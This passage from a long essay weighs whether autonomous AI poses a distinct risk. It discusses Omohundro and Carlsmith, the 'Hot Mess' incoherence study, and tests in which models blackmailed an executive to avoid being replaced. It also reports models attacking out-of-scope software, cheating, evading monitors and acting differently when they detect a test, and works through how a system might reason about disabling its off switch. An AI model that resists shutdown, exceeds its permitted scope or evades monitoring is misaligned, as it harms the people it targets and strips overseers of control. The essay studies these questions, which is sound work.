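Samuel allowed for an apparent exception in which a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of its makers. He thought the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also expected understanding to come before capability, but today's systems, which are not copies of the brain, became very capable before anyone understood in detail how they work.

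Wiener's argument also has a gap, because people can stop a machine without understanding it. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of this within another twenty. US regulators traced part of the fall to one company's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs passed the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover before anyone had worked out what was happening.

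In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this "Flash Crash" as an example of how regulators can respond. The crash led to new limits on trading, including circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few tasks need superhuman speed, and that when one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools can do the fast parts while people keep overall control.

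A circuit breaker helps only if somebody knows in advance what to measure. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because their limbs send back no information about position. Similarly, the owner of the bottle factory could have stopped production on any day, but he didn't know that he should.

Wiener showed how speed and missing information could defeat a careful operator, but neither the factory nor the war machine in his examples tries to stay switched on. He came closest to describing a machine that does when he compared machines to slaves. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. But an intelligent slave disobeys because he has interests of his own, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire interests, which more recent writers have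 tried to do.

### Whether Samuel's argument would also apply to people

Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

But people also get their aims from somewhere. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, thought a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes program people at birth and the rest depends on what they absorb from life. If a machine cannot act for itself because all its aims came from outside, then it seems that Samuel could not act for himself either.

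He could reply that human choices do not result wholly from earlier causes. His case against Wiener would then depend on a long-disputed view of free will that most philosophers do not hold. Compatibilists, the largest group in surveys of philosophers, think that people act freely when they act on their own desires and reasoning, even if earlier causes produced both. On this view, tracing a desire to its source does not show that it belongs to somebody else.

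He could also say that a programmer deliberately gives a machine its aims, whereas nobody designs a child. This is a real difference, but it matters only to the extent that the programmer succeeds. An article in Creative Computing (1977) called it wrong to assume that programmers can accurately predict what their programs will do. It was referring to programs that respond to clues from their surroundings, diagnose their own failures and change themselves to improve.

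None of this shows that machines have wills, but it shows that whether they do matters less than Samuel thought. His phrase about subsidiary intentions already describes how things can go wrong. In version C of the power grid example, the system hides the fault reports because it was instructed to keep reported outages low. Even if that aim derives entirely from the managers, the equipment still fails in the hot week.

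Wiener had once agreed with Samuel. Samuel quotes a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener saw no danger of an independent will in machines, only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel attributed this confidence to Wiener's belief that computers would always be far simpler than brains. By 1981 Samuel no longer accepted that reason, because he thought the gap in complexity had narrowed greatly, but he insisted that Wiener's early conclusion was still valid and offered no other reason for it.

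### Three marks of autonomy

It is easier to judge autonomy by what a system does than by whether it has a will. Bengio and colleagues define abilities such as deception in this way, by observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about consciousness. Three marks are useful:

- The system chooses means to its objective that nobody specified.
- It persists when circumstances change, and tries another way if the first one fails.
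- It works around correction, so that when people try to stop or change it, it acts to prevent them.

A system with the first two marks is autonomous in the usual sense, but it might still accept correction without difficulty. The argument for a separate risk therefore depends heavily on the third mark.

| System | Chooses its own means | Persists when circumstances change | Works around correction |
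|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it can only turn the heating on or off | In one narrow way, by reheating a room after someone opens a window | No, anyone can turn it down |
| Selling program in the Flash Crash | Hardly, because a formula set the size of its orders | Yes, it kept selling as prices collapsed | No, it had no means of getting round the pause |
| Version C of the grid | Yes, nobody suggested hiding reports | Probably, if it looks for another method when the first fails | Unclear |

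A trading program that had learned its strategy from past data would meet the first criterion more fully. It might learn, for example, to move the price by placing large orders and then cancelling them. This is illegal in many markets, and the program's owners might not know it was happening.

It is unclear whether Version C shows the third mark, because fault reports add to the number of reported outages and are also how managers learn that something is wrong. By hiding them, the system prevents its own correction, but this could be a side effect of improving its score. The managers could test this by asking repair crews to phone a separate office whose records don't count towards the score. If the system leaves the phone line alone, it was probably only pursuing the score. If it diverts the calls, it is acting to avoid correction.

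A system can work around correction without having a will or even a plan. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without intending to, and doctors still have to treat a resistant infection differently from a broken leg, which doesn't adapt to treatment.

*Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener from the same period, appeared beside a reply like Samuel's. The interview quotes a Dr Fano, who says that a computer in irresponsible hands may be dangerous "just like a knife", and that nobody would ban knives for that reason. The comparison was fair for a computer whose users chose both the goal and the method. But a knife has none of the three marks, so the comparison becomes less apt with each one that a system acquires.

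### The argument for a distinct risk

The modern argument says how a machine could come to resist its makers without having interests in the way a slave does. It has five premises:

1. People will build systems that pursue objectives over long tasks with little supervision.
2. Training can leave such a system with an objective that its developers did not intend.
3. For most objectives, a system will do better if it gains resources and avoids correction.
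4. A system that acts accordingly works against its own repair, which a broken tool does not do.
5. Such a system could gain enough power to harm a whole society before people stopped it.

If all five are true, careful users could face a catastrophe. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is the best-known early statement of the third premise. He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off, and would try to acquire more computing power to improve its play.

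In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they are strategically aware, meaning their model of the world includes what they would gain or lose by having power over people. He then estimated the probability of each step towards an existential catastrophe by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

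| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, with severe effects | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
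| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The individual numbers are educated guesses, and a critic who halves any one of them halves the total. His threshold is far higher than harm to one society, so the same reasoning would make a lesser catastrophe more likely than 5%.

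### The proposal to build only tools

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that people could avoid the danger by building AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. An agent finds the action that would best achieve a goal and performs it, while a tool AI would find the same action, explain its likely results, list alternatives and leave the decision to a person. In version C, a tool AI would have had to recommend hiding the fault reports, and the managers would presumably have refused.

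Human review works if the manager understands the recommendation. A route on a map is easy to check, but a plan for running a power grid might have thousands of steps, one of which changes how the log filters incoming messages. A summary of the plan would have to flag that step, and a system that didn't identify what its managers cared about could easily leave it out. Wiener's problem then returns, because the manager would be approving the plan without knowing about the change.

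A second difficulty is competition. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will displace tools for two reasons. The first is that human approval slows tools down. If a task has 1,000 steps and a person needs a minute to approve each one, the approvals take almost 17 hours however fast the AI is. A trading firm that worked like this would lose money to one that didn't. The second reason is that agents can become more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on will learn more than one that only answers questions, so even a developer who only wanted a better adviser would be tempted to build an agent.

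Branwen seems to have been right about the direction of development. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months. Karnofsky also changed his mind about the danger, arguing in a 2022 essay that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined. His proposal survives in a more modest form. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers are trying to separate a system's ability to predict from its ability to act, so that a predictor with no goals could help supervise agents.

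### Who decides how much control to hand over

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of Branwen's argument. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that when a person must approve every action, usually either the person starts approving without real review or a less safe competitor wins. But they argue that people can keep control without approving every action. People decide what a system can reach, and they have many options between approving everything and approving nothing.

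Most of these options come from ordinary engineering. An organisation can give a system access only to what its task requires, record what it does, make its actions reversible, and set limits at which it stops automatically. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. In version C, the company could have given the AI system read-only access to the fault log. The system might then have looked for another way to lower the number, but it would have had fewer ways to do so.

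Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect AI to become more capable indefinitely but think society can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. By their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that this is possible, and so concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a company's algorithm. Version C is more like social media, because the grid's figures looked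 excellent until the equipment failed, whereas a car crash is obvious at once.

The essay also leaves out military AI, which is a reasonable way to limit a long essay but excludes the case that worried Wiener most, in which nobody has time to intervene and a rival may be moving faster. Burck reported a similar fear in 1964, that military computers would react too quickly for the people officially making the judgements. Even for civilian uses, Bengio and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to discourage companies from limiting a system's access when the limits are expensive.

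People decide how much control to hand over to a system, and someone who believes autonomous systems pose a distinct risk can agree with this. They worry that sensible people will hand over too much because of misleading evidence, for instance when a system behaved well in every test.

### Whether testing would reveal an unintended objective

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, people give the system an imperfect substitute for what they want, as the managers did in version C. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained one AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

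Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a mistake could go uncorrected long enough to cause a catastrophe. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so a system without common sense would never reach that stage.

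This is a good answer to stories about machines that take every command literally. It is less convincing against misgeneralisation, because the coin-collecting agent would pass any number of tests in which the coin stayed where it was. The essay includes a similar example. A sepsis-prediction tool made by the company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually happened after the doctor had recognised the problem.

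Gradual deployment also helps less if a system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, as some models have done in experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch deception. They may be right, but their argument then relies on a prediction that methods for detecting deception will improve faster than systems' ability to hide it, rather than on the claim that unsafe systems will fail early tests.

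They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until later measurements ruled this out. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty. The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but a speculative risk is not necessarily small, and it would have been unwise to ignore the asteroid before the better measurements arrived.

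### Why a system might resist correction

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, has argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In his view, humans have such drives because evolution produced them, and a machine would have them only if somebody built them in. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, replied that a robot told to fetch the coffee already has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

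For example, suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing a task if nobody interrupts it. Disabling its off switch takes effort and lowers that chance to 85%, but then nobody can interrupt it. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 1% chance each day that somebody will turn it off.

If the system leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing a one-day task is 0.9 × 0.99 = 89%, which is better than the 85% it gets by disabling the switch. On a 60-day task, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.99^60, or about 49%. A system that always maximized its chance of success would therefore leave the switch alone on tasks of up to five days and disable it on longer ones. It would do this without fearing death or wanting power, and tests on short tasks would not reveal the problem.

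The example assumes that the system's only goal is to finish its task. If developers could make it treat disabling the switch as a failure, it would leave the switch alone however long the task was. The third premise is therefore less independent than it looks. Resistance to correction is likely if training omits this restraint or instils a version that fails in unfamiliar conditions, and unlikely if training succeeds.

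Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection. They agree that training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period often goes wrong, and mention an agent in a boat-racing game that circled forever to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. They think such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. This is probably true of the boat-racing agent, but developers discard or retrain agents that fail in this way, and the ones they keep will be effective.

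The fourth premise, that such a system works against its own repair, needs some qualification because ordinary failures can also make repair harder. In the AWS outage, for example, the restarting servers created more work than they could finish. But those servers did not respond to the engineers' efforts, so each failed attempt ruled something out. A system that works around correction may instead learn from a failed attempt what to avoid next time. Bengio and colleagues note that penalising models for evading oversight can produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead.

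The fifth premise, about power, has the least evidence. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought that agents could not yet operate independently for long enough to escape human control, though incidents later that year suggest that this judgement may already be out of date. They add that an AI system's capabilities and its tendency to misuse them are not enough without access to something important, such as an energy grid or a cloud computing platform. Version C has that access, but its operator could ruin one region's grid without coming close to gaining power over a society.

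### Whether building the system was the real error

Defenders of the amplification view can accept all five premises and still say that the catastrophe began with a person, because somebody chose to build and release the system. This is always true if human error is defined broadly. Under a narrower definition, a catastrophe counts as human error only if the builders departed from what the task required, given what they could have known.

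Suppose a company tests a system for a year, independent experts find nothing wrong, and the system fails only in conditions nobody could have reproduced beforehand. By this standard the builders made no error, and the system's choice of means has to be part of the explanation. If the company instead knew its tests were unreliable and released the system to beat a rival, it made a serious error.

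The second case may be more realistic. Wiener published his warning in 1960, and Omohundro and Carlsmith have since added detail, so a company could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger. The amplification view's best answer to the argument about careful users is therefore that truly careful people would not build such a system until they could correct it reliably.

Someone who blames a catastrophe on the people who chose to build an autonomous system still accepts that the system poses a distinct risk. Keeping a tiger in a garden is a mistake only because tigers are dangerous. In the same way, building an autonomous system could be reckless only if the system might do harm that its users' care would not prevent.

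Competition makes this even harder, because a company that understands the danger may expect its rivals to continue even if it stops, as a crew does in Morrow's overfishing example.

### Capable systems in malicious hands

A catastrophe might not need an autonomous system. Carlsmith's argument requires advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, but people could supply some of these. An intelligence agency might have an AI system that was very good at breaking into computers and influencing opinion but had no aims of its own. The agency's officers could decide whom to attack, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, had no goals, and people spent years planning how to use it.

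If this is right, the danger could arrive sooner than the one Carlsmith describes. It would begin once AI could give a small group overwhelming power, even if no one had built a system that made its own plans.

The officers and their AI could be treated as one larger agent that has all three properties, in which case Carlsmith's argument covers them too. But the human involvement makes a practical difference. Officers have to communicate, which investigators can detect, and laws and threats can deter them. A person can also direct only so many systems at a time, a limit autonomous systems don't have. These differences mostly suggest that a human-directed attack would be easier to contain, which gives some support to the view that autonomy is an additional danger.

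A catastrophe of this kind would fit the amplification view well, since it would be version B of the grid example on a much larger scale. But it would not show that every catastrophe must start with malice or error.

Autonomy would also make misuse more dangerous. A saboteur who needs fifty accomplices risks one of them refusing or going to the police. With fifty AI agents, that risk disappears unless their developers have trained them to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think such training will always be brittle, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would rely mainly on defences at the target, such as email filters and better protection for critical infrastructure, which could stop a misaligned system as well as a criminal.

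## Experiments on how AI systems fail

If autonomous systems are a distinct source of danger, they should sometimes fail by steadily pursuing something their users did not want. If they are only complicated tools, their failures should look more like industrial accidents, with something different going wrong each time. To look for evidence, some researchers ask a model the same question many times and check whether its errors are consistent. Others put a model in a situation where breaking an instruction would help it reach an objective, and count how often it breaks the instruction.

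### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took the first approach, using an old method from statistics. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0 and a model answers it many times. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and 0. The variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The mean squared error is then

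error = bias² + variance

and error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, or variance ÷ error.

| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Alternately 3 and −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 or 1 at random | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but the first makes the same kind of error every time, as a system with the wrong target would. The second model's errors vary, and they point to no consistent target except the right one.

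The phrase "hot mess" comes from a blog post by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who pointed out that fears of misalignment usually assume a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal very consistently. Humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, often behave in inconsistent and self-defeating ways.

Few real tasks have a number as the answer, so the researchers adapted the formula. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave to each option. For programming, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. The tasks included questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's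 Qwen3.

The researchers normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the science and general-knowledge tests, they used ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set. They also let the Anthropic and OpenAI models spread their probability over several options, so that a model could express uncertainty without picking a different letter each time.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

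The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning a model wrote before answering. The researchers sorted the questions by average reasoning length and found this pattern on every task. In programming, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions a model took. On one safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in almost every sample.

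Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length of reasoning. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer group were much less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, offers a different explanation for the scatter in models' answers. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. This is a good objection to the claim that long reasoning makes models incoherent, but it matters less to somebody who plans to use a model for long, hard tasks, because the errors would be inconsistent either way.

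Telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that more reasoning gives a model more chances to correct its mistakes. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question.

### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind on the general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this trend on the hardest questions noisy.

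They found a clearer trend in an artificial task, which was to find the lowest point of a valley-shaped mathematical function that curves fifty times more sharply in one direction than in another. An ordinary program moved toward that point in steps of fixed length. The researchers trained language models of different sizes to copy these steps, writing out the numbers digit by digit, and then ran each model on its own from new starting points. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

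The third piece of evidence was a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's blog post. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged something to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong user RobertM, disputes the emphasis on size. He points out that for Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. One of the paper's researchers replied in the LessWrong comments that two of the three main comparisons show a clear rise in error-incoherence with intelligence. Those two are the survey and the artificial valley. The third, which tests language models on real questions, has mixed results and seems the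 most relevant.

RobertM also argues that the small models in the valley missed the bottom because they lacked ability, not because they were given the wrong objective. The researcher answered that trends in small systems have often held for much larger ones. This is true of overall error rates. But every model in that experiment was trained on the right objective, so even a reliable trend would not predict what happens when the objective is wrong.

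The survey also gives reason to doubt that incoherence is reassuring. One commenter remarked that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it is far more capable.

### Averaging many answers

If errors are inconsistent, people can reduce them by combining answers. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that answers 5 or 1 at random, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1. The total error would fall from 13 to 10, because the 9 that comes from bias would remain. Error-incoherence would fall from 31% to 10%.

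The two kinds of error need different defences. Redundancy protects against scatter, but it fails against a consistent error for the same reason that a hundred essential systems can fail together if they share a component. Even for scatter, the researchers accept that averaging several attempts is impractical for most actions in the world. An agent that has deleted a company's database, for example, usually cannot go back and try again.

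### What the study does not measure

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They acknowledge the most important limit on this conclusion, which is that it may not apply where people have specified the training objective badly. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, because a multiple-choice question has a correct answer and the valley has a lowest point. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink.

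Version C of the power grid example is a case of this kind, and a more capable system would have hidden the fault reports more reliably. The study therefore provides little evidence about one of the two routes to an unintended objective, and the researchers recommend more work on that route.

RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence". The measure is a ratio, so it ignores how large the error is, and it doesn't match what people normally mean by a coherent agent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of over 99.9%, although it would almost always be right. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0.

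The conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", and a revised version calls it "error-incoherence". One of the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another apologised for the hastily written accompanying blog post, but defended the paper. He thought it would be much better to have a model with high variance and tiny bias, because any unwanted goal would differ between copies of the model and over time.

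The two sides also disagree about what training is likely to produce. Hägele and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a language model to pursue a fixed objective without considerable effort in training, because models that do so are a tiny fraction of all possible models. RobertM replies that the same is true of models that write grammatical English, yet companies know how to train those. The researcher accepted this, but said that companies work to reduce errors in general and have no reason to care whether the remaining errors are bias or variance. He may be right about most errors, but consistent errors are easier to notice and correct in testing, unless they improve the system's score.

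*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies. The models tested are also dated, since Hägele and colleagues did the work in summer 2025 and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026.

### Tests of acting against instructions

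The second group of experiments tests directly for harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and included information it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

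Most of the models did not resort to blackmail when nobody threatened to replace them and their assigned goal did not conflict with the company's. Direct instructions against such behaviour made it much less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and knew of no case of this behaviour in real use.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. The model may behave better when it detects a test, in which case laboratory results would understate the danger. But the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, so it is also possible that a model already heading towards blackmail was less likely to comment that the scenario looked artificial.

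The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested more recent models and reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. By AISI's definition, a model cheats when it tries to complete its task by doing something that its instructions expressly forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

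In September AISI published a simulation in which models could attack software outside the scope of a security exercise. Some models carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

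These percentages probably come from a small number of runs. Astra's and Sol's would fit a test with 48 runs per model, in which Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol completed 3. If so, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, and GPT-5.5's could be as high as 6% or 7%. Even then, chance alone would be unlikely to produce so large a gap between Astra and Sol.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives some support to the amplification view, because Astra's instructions may have been unclear. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. A human contractor might well have taken that as a yes. But Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It also completed an occasional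 attack after AISI had reworded its instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. The attacks after that change are the best evidence here for a distinct risk, because a more careful user could not have improved the instructions much further.

OpenAI judged the same model more favourably. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI used tasks from its employees' everyday work, while AISI drew on what had gone wrong in earlier incidents. A model could usually behave better than its predecessor but still behave worse in the rare situations that matter most for a catastrophe. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of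 observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Whether an inconsistent failure can have a purpose

These tests seem to conflict with the idea that AI fails like a hot mess, partly because of how incoherence is measured. Suppose a run scores 1 if the model completes a forbidden attack and 0 if it does not, and the target is 0. If the model completes the attack in a fraction p of runs, its average score is p, so the bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error is their sum, p. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore 1 − p.

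| Model and forbidden act | Share of runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated attack | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated attack | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.5, simulated attack | 0% | Undefined, as there is no error |

By this measure, Sol's attacks are almost entirely incoherent, but only because Sol usually didn't make them. Completing an attack requires a model to take many steps that all serve the same end. The formula gives the same result for a rare plan as for a rare slip, so variation between runs cannot show that any single run lacked a goal. The hot mess study lists consistency within a single run among the things it did not measure.

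It also affects one of their replies. RobertM complained that they had assumed there would be no deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. The researcher answered that a schemer would appear as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. That is right for a system that schemes on nearly every run, but one that schemes on 5% of runs would appear as 95% variance.

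Variation between runs can still make a catastrophe less likely, depending on how many copies of a system it would take to cause one. Suppose fifty copies of a model act independently, and each has a 6.3% chance of attempting an attack. If one copy is enough to do the damage, the chance of such an attempt is 1 − 0.937^50, or about 96%. If all fifty have to take part, the chance is effectively zero. The hot mess finding is therefore most reassuring about attacks that need many copies to pursue the same goal, provided the copies cannot persuade one another.

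The experiments also make it doubtful that "accident" and "pursuit of a wrong goal" cover all the possibilities. Under AISI's definition, a model cheats when it pursues the goal it was given by means it was told not to use. That is closer to version C, where the grid's operating system hid reports to meet its managers' target, than to a machine with strange goals of its own. In the blackmail runs, the model was trying to prevent its own replacement, which is closer to resisting correction.

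A later test gives strong evidence that models can keep track of a goal through a long task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the target in every completed run, with median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours respectively. They formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

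The models had been told to break in, so the test measured their ability rather than their obedience. It was also easier than a real attack because no security staff were responding, the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Successful runs also don't show what form failures take. But a system that can work towards an assigned objective for 15 hours could presumably do the same for an unintended one.

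### Lessons from research on apes

All the tests of disobedience require someone to interpret what a model did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at AISI, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, and some observers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may just have seen water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but found from video recordings that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers.

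Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI research. Much of it relied on striking anecdotes, and many studies lacked a clear hypothesis or a control condition. Researchers used words such as "scheming" and "pretending" without establishing that a model had the beliefs and intentions those words imply. They also had no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, so it was unclear what result would have proved them wrong. Some models had been told to achieve a goal at all costs, and may have been following that instruction or playing a part in a story.

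Later work answers some of these objections. Anthropic's researchers and AISI both report rates over repeated runs rather than relying on a single transcript. The blackmail study compared runs with and without a threat of replacement, and AISI compared three models and changed the wording of its instructions. AISI's definition of cheating also avoids mental language, so an evaluator can check whether an action was out of scope without deciding what the model believed.

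The artificial scenarios remain a concern. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, since a model may behave differently once it notices signs that a scenario is simulated. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that recognises a test might hide bad behaviour from its testers, or it might attack more freely because it has worked out that nobody can get hurt. AI agents have since taken unsanctioned actions against real systems, so such behaviour is not limited to invented settings.

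Reading a model's reasoning would help separate these explanations, but this method may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to.

The lack of a theory is the hardest objection to answer. "The model wants to survive" and "the model continues the story it was given" both predict blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. A more useful experiment would distinguish between such explanations. For example, researchers could add an easy, permitted way for the model to finish its assigned task before it is replaced. A model trying only to complete the task should take that option and leave the executive alone, while one that resisted replacement for its own sake might still blackmail him. AISI has begun to study how a model's surroundings affect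 whether it acts against its user's intentions, and in October 2026 it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized attack.

AISI also found that information from earlier incidents was valuable for designing tests. But such tests look for kinds of failure that have already happened. AISI describes finding new kinds of failure, which no earlier model has shown, as an urgent and open technical question.

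## Who is responsible when a system chooses its own means

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked software that its instructions had put out of bounds. Some philosophers think that if a system did this to a real company's software, there might be nobody to blame. That would be a problem for the amplification view, whose defenders expect to find a person's error or ill will behind every catastrophe.

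### Control and foresight

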